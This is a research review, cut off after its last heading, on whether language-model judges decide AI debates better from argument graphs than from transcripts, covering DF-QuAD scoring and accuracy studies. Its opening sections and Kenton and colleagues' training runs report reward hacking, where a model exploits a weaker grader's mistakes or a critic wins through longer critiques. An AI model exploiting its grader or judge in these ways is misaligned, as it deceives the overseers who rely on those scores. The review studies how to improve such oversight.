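# Do language-model judges decide debates better from argument graphs than from prose transcripts?

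## What does a debate judge read, and how is a debate written as an argument graph?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. The judge usually reads a prose transcript of the speeches, in the order the debaters made them. Researchers in computational argumentation, the branch of AI that represents arguments formally, instead write a debate as a graph in which each argument is a node and each link shows that one argument attacks or supports another. A language model can read such a graph as text, or a formula can compute a verdict from it.

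### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

Much of the training of language models depends on a grader, either a person or another model, that scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the grader is weaker than the model it grades, training also rewards outputs that exploit the grader's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reproduced this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed grader. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When the model also played a critic who attacked each solution before the grader scored it, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps.

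In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where this holds, honesty should be the winning strategy, and the judge can reach correct verdicts on matters it could not have settled alone. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that has to be tested in each setting.

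They also offer an analogy from complexity theory. Let *H* be a judge that can run only quick checks (a polynomial-time algorithm). Alone, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If a model supplies an answer *x* for *H* to check, *H* can settle any question *q* of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which is the class NP. Letting an opponent reply with any objection *y* extends this to $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, and each further turn adds a quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, *H* can settle any question in PSPACE under perfect play, a class thought to be much larger than NP.

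For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge has to do only some addition and one primality check. This assumes perfect debaters, and Irving and colleagues say they do not expect real systems to reach that level.

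Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Many compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy gave no improvement. Weaker model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some did worse. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on code and logic problems, and debate beat consultancy in three. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

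Format might help with that second failure, where a judge repeats an objection without testing it, by making clear which claim the objection is aimed at. But a weak model might still be unable to check the objection.

### The same debate as a transcript and as a graph

Irving and colleagues illustrate their game with a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that there is an expedited service. With Bob's reason made explicit, his case and the attack on it fill four lines:

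1. "Go to Bali, not Alaska." (Bob)
2. "Bali is warm at this time of year." (Bob)
3. "Your passport won't get here before the trip to Bali." (Alice)
4. "With the expedited service it takes two weeks." (Bob)

This is a transcript. It doesn't mark what each line is for, so the reader has to work out that line 3 is an objection to line 1 and that line 4 answers line 3. That is easy with four lines but harder in longer debates. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of one act of the play *Twelve Angry Men* that has 39 arguments, with several arguments converging on one claim and single arguments bearing on several others. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) analyses European Parliament debates with 107 to 198 arguments each.

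Irving and colleagues' original proposal deals with branching by limiting the debate to a single line of argument. In their account, the full reason for an answer is a tree of every relevant point and counterpoint, far too large to show to anyone. Two strong debaters trace one path through that tree, each choosing the best argument available at every turn, so the path is evidence about the rest of the tree. A debater who abandons a line of argument loses. Under those rules the judge needs only the sequence of statements, because there are no branches to track. Ordinary debates do not follow those rules, and free-text experiments do not impose them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) contrasts its own free-text debates, in which debaters quote evidence and the judge can interject, with other debate experiments that imposed an explicit recursive structure to make the judge's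 work more efficient. Those experiments constrained the debaters, whereas an argument graph can impose structure on a debate that has already taken place.

We can turn the holiday debate into a graph by treating each line as one argument and giving it a letter. The disputed answer, "Go to Bali", is the root claim *r*, the node on which the judge gives the verdict. The warm weather (*p*) supports *r*, the late passport (*c*) attacks *r*, and the expedited service (*d*) attacks *c*.

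A graph with attack and support links and no numbers is a bipolar argumentation framework, or BAF. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, also gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is the argument's strength before anyone counts its attackers and supporters. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, write a QBAF as $\langle A, R^-, R^+, \tau \rangle$: a finite set of arguments, a set of attacks, a set of supports and a function that assigns the base scores. Drop $\tau$ and what remains is a BAF. With scores invented for the purpose, the holiday debate is

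$$A=\{r,p,c,d\},\quad R^+=\{(p,r)\},\quad R^-=\{(c,r),(d,c)\}$$

$$\tau(r)=0.5,\quad \tau(p)=0.8,\quad \tau(c)=0.6,\quad \tau(d)=0.7.$$

The first letter in each pair acts on the second. Bob's rebuttal *d* never touches the root directly, but it helps Bob's side because it attacks an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues give the general rule: an argument counts in favour of a claim if the path from one to the other contains an even number of attacks, and against it if the number is odd. (In a graph with several paths, the same argument can fall on both sides.)

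A language model takes text as input, so the graph needs a written form. Writing it out as a string is serialization. The shortest version is an edge list:

```
p supports r
c attacks r
d attacks c
```

JSON, a common format for structured data, has room for the wording and the base scores as well:

```json
{
  "arguments": [
    {"id": "r", "text": "Go to Bali, not Alaska.", "base_score": 0.5},
    {"id": "p", "text": "Bali is warm at this time of year.", "base_score": 0.8},
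    {"id": "c", "text": "The passport will arrive too late.", "base_score": 0.6},
    {"id": "d", "text": "The expedited service takes two weeks.", "base_score": 0.7}
  ],
  "links": [
    {"from": "p", "to": "r", "type": "support"},
    {"from": "c", "to": "r", "type": "attack"},
    {"from": "d", "to": "c", "type": "attack"}
  ]
}
```

Sanayei and colleagues group the links by target, so *r* is listed with "(p, support), (c, attack)" and *c* with "(d, attack)". All of these forms contain the same links, but a model may reason better over some than others.

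Researchers build argument graphs from debates in quite different ways. Cunningham and colleagues take sentences from the debate and have a language model classify pairs of them as support, attack or neither. A speech can only attack or support earlier speeches. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, have a model write new arguments from each speaker's standpoint. In their two-level version, every speaker contributes one argument about the root claim, then one supporting and one attacking argument aimed at that first layer, so a debate with four speakers becomes a graph of 13 nodes. The model may add reasons from its own knowledge, so the judge may read arguments that no debater put forward.

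### How a formula computes a verdict from the graph

A gradual semantics is a rule that computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. With language models, researchers most often use the gradual semantics DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for decision-support software.

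The rule has two steps, which Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, set out case by case. It begins by combining all the attackers of an argument into one number, and all its supporters into another. For attackers with strengths $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and supporters with strengths $s_1,\dots,s_m$,

$$v_a = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i), \qquad v_s = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-s_j),$$

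and an argument with no attackers has $v_a = 0$, just as one with no supporters has $v_s = 0$. The rule then moves the argument's base score $\tau$ up or down according to which number is larger:

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a,\\ \tau & \text{if } v_s = v_a,\\ \tau - \tau\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a > v_s. \end{cases}$$

Net support moves an argument's strength from its base score part of the way toward 1, and net attack moves it part of the way toward 0, so the strength always stays between 0 and 1.

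The calculation starts at the edge of the graph and works inwards. Nothing attacks or supports *p* or *d*, so they keep their base scores of 0.8 and 0.7. The passport objection *c* has one attacker, *d*, and no supporters, so its strength falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18. The root claim has one supporter, *p*, at 0.8 and one attacker, *c*, at 0.18. The difference is 0.62, so the root claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.81.

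Someone has to choose a threshold to turn that number into a verdict. Han and colleagues accept the root claim at 0.5 or above, so the verdict here is Bali. Freedman and colleagues use two thresholds and return "uncertain" for any number between them.

Without Bob's rebuttal *d*, *c* keeps its full 0.6 and the root ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60. Bob still wins, but by less. The rebuttal would have decided the debate if his opening reason *p* had been 0.5 instead of 0.8, because the root would then end at 0.45 without *d* and 0.66 with it.

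Han and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, which they picked to show their method working. It is a public debate on whether competitive sport should accept performance-enhancing drugs, and the root claim is that the side in favour wins over more of the audience. A model that read the debate directly gave the claim 0.385. The graph contained two rebuttals aimed at arguments against the claim. With the weights of those two links set to zero the root came out at 0.4918, and with the links restored it came out at 0.5261, which crossed the threshold and matched what the audience did. (Their version of DF-QuAD multiplies each argument's strength by a weight for the link. With all weights at 1 it is the rule above.)

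When the root starts at 0.5, its formula reduces to $0.5 + 0.5\,(v_s - v_a)$, and the verdict depends only on whether the combined support is stronger than the combined attack. This is why Cunningham and colleagues fix the base scores of the proposals under debate at 0.5, and Freedman and colleagues do the same with the claims they check. Han and colleagues also try setting the root's base score to a model's own estimate of the answer after reading the debate, which can change the verdict. In the holiday example without the rebuttal, a root that starts at 0.2 finishes at 0.36 and loses, although the support is stronger than the attack. A verdict computed this way depends on both the graph and the model's estimate, so a gain in accuracy could come from either.

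*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) proves that, under this rule, raising the base score of an argument on the root's side can never lower the root's strength, and adding an argument against the root can never raise it. A person who corrects one score therefore knows which way the verdict can move.

*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) compares three gradual semantics and reports that under DF-QuAD, a single attacker or supporter with a base score near 1 almost completely determines its target's strength, whatever the target's own base score. If a model scored Bob's rebuttal at 0.95, Alice's objection would drop to 0.03. Weak arguments also add up. Five supporters at 0.2 each combine to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, which is more than Alice's objection at its full strength. Recording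 a speech as five arguments instead of one can therefore matter as much as the speech's quality. Other rules, such as the quadratic energy semantics, weigh the same links differently.

The base scores usually come from a language model. The system in *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) prompts the model directly for its confidence in each argument. Freedman and colleagues train a separate scorer against known answers. Cunningham and colleagues give every speech argument 0.2, because that gave reasonable results in early trials. *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* (Rago, Čyras and Toni) adapts the rule to BAFs, which have no base scores. If every argument has the same base score, only the shape of the graph affects the result. In the holiday debate, Bali scores 0.625 when every base score is 0.5.

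### Four ways to reach a verdict

Experiments on debate judging use four arrangements, and results from one say little about another unless the rest of the set-up stays the same.

| Arrangement | What the model receives | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The speeches in prose, in order | The model |
| Flat list | The text of each argument, with no links | The model |
| Serialized graph | The arguments and their links, written out as text | The model |
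| Computed verdict | Arguments to score, and often to link or write as well | A gradual semantics and a threshold |

The flat list is a useful control because a graph differs from a transcript in at least two ways. It divides the debate into separate arguments and shows how they connect. If a model judges better from a graph, the gain might come entirely from the division. Giving the model the same arguments without the links separates the two effects. Sanayei and colleagues prepared their debates this way, numbering the arguments in the order they were made and removing every link, but they asked models to rank the arguments by strength rather than pick a winner. They compared the rankings with those from QuAD, the older rule from which DF-QuAD descends.

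In the third row, the model is a graph-reading judge. It sees that *d* attacks *c* but can ignore this, and it can decide that *d* is a poor argument whatever its score. The computed verdict removes that freedom only at the last step. By then, a language model has typically written or extracted the arguments and scored them, and the formula applies any mistaken score without anyone checking it.

Han and colleagues ran something close to all four on the same debates, which is rare. They call them Direct LLM, Text-Judge, Graph-Judge and Qnt-Arg. Some comparisons between adjacent methods are better controlled than others. Text-Judge differs from Direct LLM in content as well as format, because Text-Judge reads arguments that a model wrote from the speakers' standpoints. Graph-Judge receives the links that Text-Judge lacks, but it also receives the scores and another model's estimate of the answer,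 so a difference between their results might not come from the links. The comparison between Graph-Judge and Qnt-Arg is the best controlled of the three, because both use the same arguments, links, scores and prior estimate and differ only in whether a model or DF-QuAD does the final weighing.

### What counts as a correct verdict

Verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a label, and the label can be either of two quite different things.

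Researchers who study debate as oversight normally count a verdict as right if it picks the true answer, however well the other side argued. Kenton and colleagues compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Elasky and colleagues run the proposed code against test cases, and check solutions to grid puzzles against a hidden solution. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

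The other kind of label is the recorded winner. All six of the debate datasets that Han and colleagues use have labels of this kind. They record which side gained more audience support, whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court, whether a reply changed the mind of the person who started an online discussion, which side won on a debating website or in a collection of Chinese debates, and what Wikipedia's editors decided to do with an article. In the drugs debate, the side in favour gained 19 percentage points of audience support and the side against lost 4, so the correct verdict is that the side in favour won. The label doesn't show whether sport ought to accept the drugs, a question that may have no true answer.

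A judge can be good at predicting which answer is correct and bad at predicting which debater the audience will prefer, or the other way round. If a fluent debater persuades the audience of a false answer, a judge that checks the claims will pick the opponent, while a judge that has learned what audiences like will pick the fluent debater. There is some evidence that the more persuasive answer and the correct one differ in practice. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar model judges deliberate, minority judges who held the correct answer gave it up more often than minority judges who held the wrong answer switched to the correct one. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, before they limited the length of critiques, the critic won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length.

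Oversight needs labels for the true answer, since a supervisor who can only predict which side will persuade people is of little use against a persuasive model that is wrong. The graph experiments only partly meet this need. Han and colleagues study real debates, but their labels record who won. Freedman and colleagues use labels for whether a claim is true, false or uncertain, but one model writes the arguments for both sides and no debater is trying to win. The difference between truth and persuasiveness also affects the base scores, because a sound argument can fail to persuade an audience. Scores for an argument's validity therefore measure something slightly different from what determines a recorded winner.

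## How accurate are model judges that read prose transcripts?

The accuracy of model judges that read prose transcripts is the baseline an argument graph has to beat, and it depends mostly on what the judge can see. Debate improved accuracy most in experiments where the debaters could read a document that the judge could not. When the judge could see the whole problem, debate helped some judges, made no difference to others and made a few less accurate.

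### Judges that cannot see the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and debated for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw the question, both answers and a transcript of at most 900 words, but not the story. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quote as verified if it matched the text. Model judges favoured longer speeches and answers in certain positions, so Khan and colleagues capped speech length and ran each judgement twice, with the answers in swapped order the second time.

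With no help, model judges chose the right answer 48% of the time, about the same as guessing between two options. They reached 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. A judge that read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading. Human judges did better in each case, scoring 60% alone, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much of this came from the quotes. When debaters could argue but not quote, accuracy fell, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was higher with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. On these questions, the judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing parts of the story, while the prose around the quotes helped the debater with the wrong answer.

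The human judges' mistakes support the same conclusion. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes, and in 26% that debater had not properly answered the other side. The judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, and the debate was hard to follow in 9%. A debate could have more than one of these faults. A graph made from the same speeches could not supply the better quotes that the debater left out. If model judges go wrong for similar reasons, a clearer layout could help with only a minority of their errors, at least in debates this short.

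Simpler methods can also improve a transcript judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, taking the majority of several verdicts added 4 percentage points to accuracy, and putting a few solved debates in the prompt added about 6. A graph that adds 5 points to the accuracy of a single verdict from an untuned prompt therefore does about as well as either method.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the hidden story but trained the debaters. They started from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and had it debate copies of itself, rewarding speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the original version sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They did not report how the judge did without help. Instead they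 compared debate with three kinds of consultancy on 433 questions, averaging over several stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side also sees and answers the other | 77% |

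Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant. Of those points, 7 came from comparing a case for each answer, and at most 2 came from the debaters' replies to each other. One-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, produced verdicts just as accurate as two-turn debates.

This matters for graphs because many attack links in a debate graph record replies. Arnesen and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment can't separate. The debaters may not have refuted each other in any meaningful way, or the judge may not have benefited from reading the refutations. If the replies didn't meaningfully refute anything, marking them as attacks would add nothing. If they were good but the judge failed to use them, a format that shows what each reply responds to might help.

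### Judges that see everything the debaters see

For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

In three of the tasks, as in QuALITY, the judge could not see the article. On these tasks, every model except Gemma 7B, the weakest, judged more accurately with debate than unaided. Every model, including Gemma, did better with the article than with debate.

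Five other text tasks covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden. Here the results varied by judge:

- GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

On the ninth task, which combined text with images, accuracy with debate did not differ significantly from the unaided judge's either. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. They consider the middle two judges the most informative for oversight, and conclude that debate gave those judges little or no benefit when nothing was hidden from them.

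They also read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use that objection. A graph has the best chance of correcting this kind of error because the decisive objection was already in the transcript, though the evidence is only 12 debates from one task.

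Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. The proposer writes and defends its own answer, and the critic can agree or disagree, so neither model has to argue for an answer it would itself mark wrong. This makes the comparison with consultancy fairer than in the earlier set-ups. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the speeches, and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

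They report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each label, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label and how often it uses the label when it should. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 75% of the proposed answers are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of 0.43, because it never catches a wrong answer. These scores therefore cannot be compared directly with the percentages from the other studies.

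Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B on code. On the puzzles, it raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. The change on code was only 1.4 points when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B and −0.2 points when Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B, but the experiment could have missed real effects of about 3 and 5 points, respectively.

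Where debate helped, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Elasky and colleagues showed this by removing the later speeches, and on the first pairing they also tried a simpler judge prompt and a stronger judge. The debaters in all of these runs are copies of Qwen3.5-122B, and the scores are macro-F1:

| What the judge reads | Qwen3.5-35B judge | Same judge, simpler prompt | Qwen3.5-122B judge |
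|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| The answer and the proposer's defence (consultancy) | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| The answer and the critic's first message | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

Judges scored about 0.85 after reading the critic's first message, regardless of the prompt or which model was judging. Later speeches changed almost no verdicts. In all three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own score at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge seems to have mostly adopted the critic's opinion after checking it, which would make the critic's ability the practical limit on the judge's score.

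A graph would add little to this kind of debate, because with only one answer and one objection, the judge can hardly mistake what the objection is aimed at. Graphs seem more likely to help in longer debates, or with judges that stop checking answers themselves, as the gpt-oss judge often did when there was a critic. In a review of its correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

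The middle column of the table shows how much the judge's prompt can affect a comparison. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to carry out its own worked check. Removing those instructions raised the consultancy score by 8 points and barely changed the debate score, so debate's measured advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. A prompt that happens to suit graphs better than transcripts could give graphs a false advantage of similar size.

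### Why hidden information makes the gain larger

Debate changes accuracy in two ways: it corrects some verdicts that the judge would have got wrong, and it spoils some that the judge would have got right. Let *b* be the judge's accuracy alone, *f* the share of its wrong verdicts that debate fixes, and *h* the share of its right verdicts that debate spoils. Then

$$\text{gain} = (1-b)\,f - b\,h.$$

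Suppose, using invented rates, that debate corrects 60% of a judge's wrong verdicts and reverses 10% of its right ones. A judge that guesses between two answers has an initial accuracy of *b* = 0.5, so debate improves its accuracy by 0.30 − 0.05, or 25 percentage points. At the same rates, a judge that starts at 80% improves by 0.12 − 0.08, or 4 points, and a judge that starts above about 86% becomes less accurate.

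Hiding the story lowers *b* to the level of guessing, which leaves the most room for improvement. It probably also raises *f*, because a verified quote can settle a question about a story with very little reasoning, and the judge has no other way to see that quote. When nothing is hidden, the judge already has the evidence and goes wrong by overlooking a faulty step, such as a bug in the code or a false inference. The critic can point to the step, but the judge still has to work through it to know whether the critic is right.

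In the Qwen3.5 experiment, using a stronger judge shrank debate's gain over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3. The consultancy baseline rose, while the debate score barely changed. The original judge lacked ability rather than documents, but here too debate added less when the judge needed less help. Similarly, when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself with nothing hidden from it, debate had no advantage over the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues also found no such advantage in some limited tests without a hidden text, again with the same model as debater and judge.

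Letting the judge check a few facts may not make up for missing information. The judge has to choose which claims to check, and it can credit the wrong side after confirming a claim that is true but irrelevant.

Comparing a transcript with a graph of the same debate differs from all of these experiments because the judge gets the same arguments either way, unless a model has added its own to the graph. The large gains on QuALITY came from giving the judge information it lacked. A graph that just rearranges the transcript can help only if the judge makes better use of the same arguments, so I would not expect a gain as large as the one from 48% to 76%.

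### How accuracy changes with debater strength

If debate is to supervise models that keep improving, judges should become more accurate, or at least no less accurate, as debaters get better at persuading them. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

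of their debates. The GPT-4-Turbo debater in their main experiment, which produced 16 versions of each speech and kept the most persuasive, had a rating 141 points above a plain Claude 2.1. The formula predicts that it would win about 69% of debates between them.

They rated 20 debaters in this way, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. This held for three judge models, although they did not rate the debaters identically. The reason seems to be that persuasive skill helped the honest side more. Each model was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for models with higher ratings. With consultants, however, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive.

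Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern with five debaters and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts on the tasks with a hidden article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the ratings and accuracies were closer together, with no clear trend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on what debaters say when they have no other source of information.

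Training the debater also raised the judge's accuracy slightly, by 4 points in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and it quoted about twice as many words from the story as before. It did not seem to be exploiting quirks of one judge, since an untrained GPT-4o ranked its successive versions in almost the same order as the training judge did (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants trained against the same judge, that correlation was only 0.51, and accuracy did not improve as they became more convincing.

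Elasky and colleagues did not vary the debater while holding the judge fixed, so their results say little about this trend in current models.

The accuracy figures from Khan and colleagues and from Arnesen and colleagues come from debates in which a model faces a copy of itself, so both sides improve together. If a strong debater defends the wrong answer against a weaker opponent, the verdict depends on whether its greater skill outweighs the opponent's advantage of arguing for the truth. Accuracy could then fall as the stronger debater improves, even though it rises when the two are evenly matched.

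### Adding structure without a graph

*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) keeps the transcript but changes how the judge reads it. The system gives a model one speech at a time, along with the model's own notes on earlier speeches. The model writes new notes on the speaker's arguments, evidence and responses to earlier arguments. It makes separate passes for different aspects of the debate, such as argument, sources and language, and then combines the notes into a verdict. The notes can contain much of the information in an attack link, but they are prose, and the model isn't required to note every reply.

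Debatrix was tested on 22 four-team competition debates of about 15,000 tokens each. The labels are the recorded winners, not true answers. GPT-4 named a winning team 34.85% of the time after reading the whole transcript, while Debatrix did so 51.52% of the time, although it ran on the weaker ChatGPT. A version that read speech by speech but did not judge aspects separately scored 30.30%, so reading speech by speech did not produce the gain on its own.

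GPT-4 did worse than random guessing, and Debatrix did only a little better than random guessing on a very small sample. Sixteen of the 22 debates had two winning teams, and naming either one counted as correct, so a judge that picked a team at random would be right about 43% of the time. The opening opposition, one of the four positions, won 16 of the debates, so a judge that always named it would be right 73% of the time.

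The method is still a useful comparison for graph experiments. A model that turns a debate into a graph has to analyze the debate first, so the judge receives the results of that analysis as well as the links between arguments. If that judge beats one that reads the raw transcript, the gain might come from the extra analysis rather than the links. Comparing the graph judge with a transcript judge that also receives notes on each speech would be a fairer test of what the links add.

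## How much of the argument structure survives the move from transcript to graph?

To turn a transcript into an argument graph, a person or a model has to find the arguments, decide which ones are related, and label each link as attack or support. A mistake at any step changes the graph that the judge reads or the formula evaluates. Language models are fairly good at labelling links between arguments that have already been identified. They are much worse at finding the arguments in raw text, and they tend to mark links where human annotators mark none.

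### Ranking arguments without the links

Sanayei and colleagues tested how much of a debate's structure models can infer from a flat list of arguments. They compared the models' rankings of the arguments with a reference ranking calculated from the links between them, which the models were not given.

The debates come from NoDE, a collection of annotated debates from 2014. One part covers the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, which have 39, 33 and 11 arguments and 80 links in total, 55 of them attacks. The other part has 22 short debates from DebatePedia and ProCon, websites that collect arguments for and against a claim. Three of these served as worked examples and 19 as the test set, with an average of 13 arguments and 12 links each. Every graph has at least one claim that several arguments link to. No argument has more than one outgoing link, although Sanayei and colleagues say that a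 single argument in a natural debate can bear on several others.

The reference ranking comes from QuAD, with a base score of 0.5 for every argument. Let $v_a$ and $v_s$ be the combined strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters, calculated as in DF-QuAD. With that base score, QuAD reduces to

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,v_a & \text{if it has only attackers},\\ 0.5 + 0.5\,v_s & \text{if it has only supporters},\\ 0.5 + 0.25\,(v_s - v_a) & \text{if it has both}. \end{cases}$$

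Under this rule, adding even a negligible attacker to a well-supported argument halves the benefit of its support. DF-QuAD removes that jump by using 0.5 in all three cases.

One DebatePedia graph, which has eight arguments, illustrates how the reference ranks them. Its root claim is that random breath tests deter drunk driving. An objection to that claim ranks first, at 0.75, because another argument supports it. Four arguments that nothing attacks or supports tie at 0.5, followed by the root claim at 0.49. Two arguments with one attacker each tie for last at 0.25.

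One of the four tied arguments cites a 1995 review that found that scientists widely agreed on the value of making drivers expect to be caught. Another claims, without a source, that most drunk drivers are caught through tip-offs and police chases. A model might reasonably rank the first argument higher, but the reference treats them as equal. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the model missed the links or that it judged the arguments partly on their content.

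Sanayei and colleagues used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. In the plain prompt, they asked the model to rank the arguments based on logical strength and on the attacks and supports between them. Other prompts added one or three solved debates. In the step-by-step versions, the model first discussed how each argument related to earlier ones, then listed the links, and finally ranked the arguments. They ran each model three times on each prompt.

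The table gives average correlations with the reference ranking. Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's τ uses the same scale but is based on how many pairs of items the two rankings put in the same order.

| Prompt | DebatePedia ρ | DebatePedia τ | *Twelve Angry Men* ρ | *Twelve Angry Men* τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
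| One example | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Step by step, no examples | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Step by step, one example | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Step by step, three examples | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

If there were no ties, a τ of 0.09 would mean that the model ordered about 55% of pairs the same way as the reference, and a τ of 0.42 about 71%. So the models did little better than a random order with the plain prompt. Examples and step-by-step reasoning helped a good deal, but the best average was still moderate. The highest τ for any one model on DebatePedia was 0.54, from GPT-4o with the fullest prompt.

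Larger Llama models also did better, with Llama 3.1 405B ahead of Llama 3 70B, and Llama 3 8B last. Training for step-by-step reasoning was less useful. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, matched the best of the four main models on *Twelve Angry Men* but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, where it often broke the required output format.

### Longer debates and changes of order

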